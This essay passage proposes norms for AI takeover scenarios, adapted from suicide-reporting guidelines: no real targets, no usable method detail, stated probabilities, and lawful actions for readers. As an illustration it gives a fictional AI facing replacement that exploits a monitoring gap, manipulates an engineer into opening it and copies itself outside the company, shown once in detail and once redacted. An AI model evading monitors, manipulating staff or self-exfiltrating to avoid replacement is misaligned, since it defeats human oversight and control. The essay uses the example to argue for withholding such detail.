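Scenario authors can avoid pointing readers towards a victim, though they have no attacker's name to withhold. Kokotajlo and his co-authors invented the company in *AI 2027* because they did not want to single out a real one, so the story doesn't show a real executive giving an AI the chance to destroy humanity. The document in the San Francisco case allegedly listed executives by name, and a story that put one of them in that role could suggest a target to a frightened reader.

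The drawback of using an invented company is that it cannot be held to account. Critics of a real company should be free to name it and the people who run it in an article that presents evidence and that those people can answer. A fictional account of crimes its subjects have not committed gives readers less information and gives the subjects no fair way to reply.

### How much detail a scenario needs

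No human reader could carry out most of the steps in a takeover story, so a rule against all method detail would cut a lot from the story for almost no benefit. The rule should cover only steps that a person or small group could carry out with the story's help, such as a way around a particular safeguard. The same test works for AI models trained on the text, since a model might one day use a precise account of how to evade a particular monitoring system.

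A serious objection from authors to any rule of this kind is that vague scenarios are worth less. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that much of their project's value would have been lost if they had claimed only in the abstract that a very intelligent system would find a way to win. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* explains that policies that sound good in the abstract often fail once someone has to write down what happens next. For its next scenario, the group wanted to have the United States and China agree to pause AI development. It then realised that neither country could check the other's compliance, because much of the necessary technology did not exist. So it added a crash programme to develop that technology earlier in the story, and changed its real policy priorities to match.

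This is a strong argument for detail, but the details that mattered concerned governments, incentives and the order of events, and none of them would help anyone commit a crime. The same is true of the predictions in *AI 2027* that readers can check against what happened, such as $35 billion in revenue for the invented company in 2026, 38 gigawatts of power for the world's AI systems, and a protest by 10,000 people in Washington.

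The exact method of takeover is also the least reliable part of a forecast. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare predicting the strategy of a superhuman AI to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player. If the predicted method is probably wrong, a writer loses little by leaving it out.

Vague scenarios may also persuade fewer people. AI Futures Project says that scenarios are more engaging and easier to understand than abstract arguments, which is plausible, though it cites no experiment. Even if it is right, readers are probably engaged by the people and their decisions. They can care whether an engineer will speak up in a meeting without knowing which software she maintains.

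### One passage in two versions

Examples of bad practice can cause the problem they illustrate. Reporting on Suicide, for instance, shows journalists what to avoid by printing a sentence that gives a named celebrity's method. The product, setting and account in the first passage below are therefore invented.

> Northmere was three weeks behind its rival, so its directors halved the time for safety reviews. Larkspur, the company's newest AI, was due for replacement in March. It found that the Corvane 6 monitor stopped recording for eleven minutes whenever someone opened the third maintenance page, and it asked a tired engineer to open that page during a routine repair. In those eleven minutes it copied itself to the Sallow Point data center through an account called Fen-9. The reviewer who would have noticed had moved to the sales team. Northmere told the government in May. By then Larkspur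 was running the accounts of forty companies, and nobody could switch it off without stopping their payrolls.

The second version leaves out what would help someone carry out the escape if the details were real.

> Northmere was three weeks behind its rival, so its directors halved the time for safety reviews. Larkspur, the company's newest AI, was due for replacement in March. It found a gap in the software that monitored it and got a tired engineer to open that gap during a routine repair. It copied itself to a data center outside the company before the monitoring resumed. The reviewer who would have noticed had moved to the sales team. Northmere told the government in May. By then Larkspur was running the accounts of forty companies, and nobody could switch it off without stopping their payrolls.

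The cut removes the name of the monitor, the way to interrupt it, the length of the interruption, the destination and the account, but keeps every cause. A reader can still ask whether a full safety review would have found the gap, whether a law requiring companies to report such incidents within days would have helped, and why forty companies let one AI run their payrolls. An author could test any detail by asking whether a reader needs it to understand why the event happened or what would have stopped it.

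A security specialist might object that the second version leaves out the one step that needs checking, since the story is impossible if no monitor has such a gap. The objection is fair, and the author can meet it by showing the full version to a few specialists and telling readers what they concluded. If the gap is real, the company that makes the monitor should hear about it before the public does. Such a review would add little work for *AI 2027*, which already had comments from more than 100 people.

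An AI model could still learn from the second version that AIs in stories deceive their developers. Removing that idea would mean removing the plot, and developers worried about it can filter or label the text themselves.

### Heroes and magnificent machines

The rule against glorifying attackers is the easiest to apply to fiction. It would apply to films like *Terminator 2*, whose heroes attack a developer to save the world. An author who needs such a scene can show the harm it does, such as injuries to people who had no part in the decision or damage to everyone arguing peacefully for the same cause. The evidence for the rule is indirect, and no one is known to have imitated the film's attack, so the rule is a reason to handle such plots with care but not to ban them.

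Glorifying the AI is harder to define. Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* that warnings of extinction can also advertise the technology's power. If so, writers who want readers to be wary of AI have their own reason to avoid inspiring awe. But they can't make the AI look weak when the story is about its power.

*AI 2027* does fairly well at explaining why an AI is dangerous without making it a magnificent villain. Training rewarded Agent-4, the most dangerous system up to that point in the story, for success at tasks more reliably than for honesty. *AI 2027* compares it to a chief executive who regards regulations as an annoying constraint. Nobody knows whether this tone affects AI models trained on the text, because experiments so far have compared stories about good and bad AIs without testing whether it matters how grand or dull the AI seems.

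### One cause, one future

After an attack, journalists should present each explanation as a claim, say who made it, and include competing views rather than choose one. Within days of the San Francisco firebombing, commentators had blamed the protest group Stop AI, the news media and Altman himself (Fortune, 2026). One critic quoted in the article said that when prominent figures insist extinction is imminent, nobody should be surprised if someone is "driven to extreme action". The article also quotes Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism and distinguishes groups that want to destroy technology violently from those that want regulation or a pause.

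Abrams writes that the suspect's belief in extinction led him to attack, although he has pleaded not guilty and his lawyers blame acute psychosis. A frightened reader who shares that belief could conclude that it naturally leads to violence.

In scenarios, the equivalent of reporting a single cause is presenting a single future. A scenario has to pick one path, and the more detail it gives, the more likely that path seems. AI Futures Project acknowledges this, citing research in which people rate events as more likely if they can easily imagine them. But each added step makes the whole path less likely. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole story has about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰), though a reader who finds every step convincing may end up nearly certain of the ending.

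Authors can correct this without making the story vaguer. *AI 2027* has two endings, a note that its forecast becomes much less certain after 2026, and an offer of prizes for rival scenarios. The Centre for Future Generations published five scenarios that vary by whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one developer dominates or several compete. Each scenario has two endings and a list of assumptions. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) also presents a set of possible futures, and it calls both the outcome and what can be done to shape it highly uncertain.

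Giving a scenario several endings can also mislead readers. Two endings presented side by side look equally likely, even if the author thinks one is five times as likely as the other. The simplest remedy is for the author to state the probabilities, or to say that they have none.

This rule has the weakest evidence in its original setting. In AI scenarios, its purpose would be to prevent hopelessness, which nobody has measured. It is still worth adopting because it makes the forecast more accurate, even if it prevents no harm.

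### Warnings that need repeating

The American Foundation for Suicide Prevention (AFSP) is among the bodies that advise against needless repetition. This advice also suits news of an attack. After the first days, a newspaper can report the court hearings without describing the attack again.

The rule against repetition is wrong for warnings about AI, because the genre exists to repeat them. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic in 2022 and later founded Palisade Research, which studies how AI can evade human control. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he came to think that there was plenty of research and that the field now needed people who could explain it to the public. A writer who believes a danger is real and little known cannot be expected to mention it only once.

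A norm of restraint could also silence well-informed people. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) lists several warnings from September 2026. A researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic resigned, saying the companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. Days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. All three warnings might break a rule against doomerism, even though they come from people with better information than almost any outsider.

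Franzen is more worried about people using AI to hurt other people. He can argue with the insiders only because they spoke publicly. *AI 2027* makes a similar point, since in its plot the government starts to supervise the company only after a whistleblower leaks a memo to a newspaper.

Publishing fewer warnings might not mean fewer radicalised readers. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the AI safety field long preferred to work quietly, and that this left a vacuum now partly filled by radicalised individuals. The article argues this without measuring it, and the opposite could also be true. But someone already frightened will find warnings somewhere, and may be better off finding them from people who also discuss peaceful remedies.

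A norm for scenarios should therefore cover usable methods, real targets and praise for violence, but not limit how strong or frequent warnings are. It should explicitly exempt probability estimates, whistleblowing and safety research. It may still have a chilling effect. An author could cut more than the rules require out of caution, or a company could accuse a critic of breaking them. Both are less likely with narrow rules that outsiders can check than with a general request to be less alarming.

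### What readers can do

The rule about offering a way forward has the best evidence in its original setting, but no trial has tested whether it makes frightened people less violent. It might, on the theory that grievances turn violent when people see no legitimate way to be heard.

The question tcelferact proposed, about what action the author wants readers to take, is a useful start. One commenter objected that they cared more about knowing what is true than about how readers feel, and another agreed that truth should win if the two conflict. Both are right, and the proposal is compatible with their view because it asks authors to add something without hiding anything. When someone suggested labels that would let overwhelmed readers filter out the bleakest posts, tcelferact was wary, saying that readers should not screen out only the bad news.

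A third commenter, Geoffrey Miller, preferred anger to despair. He thought despair makes people passive while moral outrage moves them to act together, although he accepted that outrage can also motivate violence. This complicates borrowing from the suicide guidelines, because making a reader less hopeless should reduce the danger to that reader, but a reader whose despair turns to fury might become more dangerous to others. Writers therefore need to suggest specific, lawful actions, such as writing to a legislator about a named bill, joining a peaceful protest, or working on the technical problem.

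AI Futures Project has already done some of this. In 2025 its blog published *What you can do about AI 2027*. Keeping such advice separate from the scenario is sensible, because a political appeal on the last page would make readers doubt that *AI 2027* is a forecast. In July 2026 the group published a second scenario, *AI 2040*, this time as a recommendation. It proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not acted. *AI 2040* is the closest thing in this genre to the stories behind the Papageno effect, although it shows governments getting through the crisis, and ordinary readers may find it hard to see a part for themselves.

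The rule should not force anyone to invent hope. An author who thinks disaster is likely can say so, and can still say what would be most worth trying and that attacking people would not help. The blogger Zvi gives a good model for the second statement in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, where he writes that violence is immoral and ineffective, and would be immoral even if it worked. The last part matters most because it also applies to a reader who thinks he has calculated that an attack would save lives. A statement against violence belongs on a campaign's website and in its response to an attack. It would be odd in a scenario that contains no violence by humans, and might even suggest the idea.

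Listing lawful actions for readers to take is useful only if governments and companies listen, and writers cannot do that for them. Abrams made this case to policymakers in an earlier article, *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy*. According to the summary in Tech Policy Press (2026), policymakers must address legitimate grievances about AI and not just police them.

### Who could write the rules and check them

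Journalists, prevention researchers and people affected by suicide helped write the American guidelines for reporting on suicide, according to Medical Xpress' *Study shows media overlook best practices when reporting a celebrity suicide death* (2019). A norm for AI scenarios would need contributions from the people who write them, a researcher who knows the evidence on contagion, a security specialist who can recognise usable detail, and someone who has been the target of threats. It would also benefit from a sceptic who thinks takeover stories are nonsense, since that person has no interest in protecting the genre.

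AI companies should comment on a draft of the rules but not control it, because many of the warnings are about them, and a company could easily present a rule against frightening people as a safety measure. Governments have a similar conflict of interest when they promote the industry.

The rules have been adapted before for writers the originals overlooked. The suicide recommendations were aimed at professional journalists, so Stanford Medicine hosts a separate set for student journalists, whose readers are at the age when contagion is most common and whose newspapers both reflect and shape the mood on campus. Scenario authors are a much smaller group than student journalists, and a few organisations produce most of the well-known scenarios. Those organisations could agree on a single page of rules without setting up a new institution.

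The quickest way to adapt the rules for journalists would be to add a paragraph on attacks against AI companies to the existing recommendations on mass shootings. It could include the missing rule on home addresses. AI also lacks a network for distributing such rules like the one in suicide prevention, where the Illinois Department of Public Health, for example, gives newsrooms the recommendations of a national alliance.

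Writers are more likely to follow rules that fit how they work. Geegan and Rhein (2026), in *Co-Creating Safe Suicide Reporting Guidelines with Journalists*, examined how journalists in Kentucky interpret the suicide guidelines and what keeps the journalists from using them. Anyone drafting rules for AI scenarios could ask scenario writers the same questions before publishing a first version, and also ask which details they would refuse to give up.

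Monitoring requires questions that different people would answer the same way. *WHO Guidelines for Responsible Coverage of Suicide in the Press*, a table used to score articles, turns the recommendations into questions such as whether an article gives a single reason for a suicide. Questions for a scenario might include whether it names a real person as responsible for the catastrophe, whether a reader could carry out any harmful step by following the text, and whether the author says how likely they think the ending is. Two people should score each scenario separately, and any question they often disagree on needs rewriting.

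An academic group or a journalism institute could do the scoring, and should expect poor results at first. When researchers checked leading American news organisations' coverage of one doctor's suicide, no article followed more than 10 of 15 recommendations that had existed for years, and some followed only two, according to The Objective's *Journalists still aren’t great at reporting on suicide*. Because there are so few AI scenarios to score, the scorers could send each author the results before publishing them, and publish the author's reply alongside. If an author can show that a detail was necessary to the argument, the rule should change.
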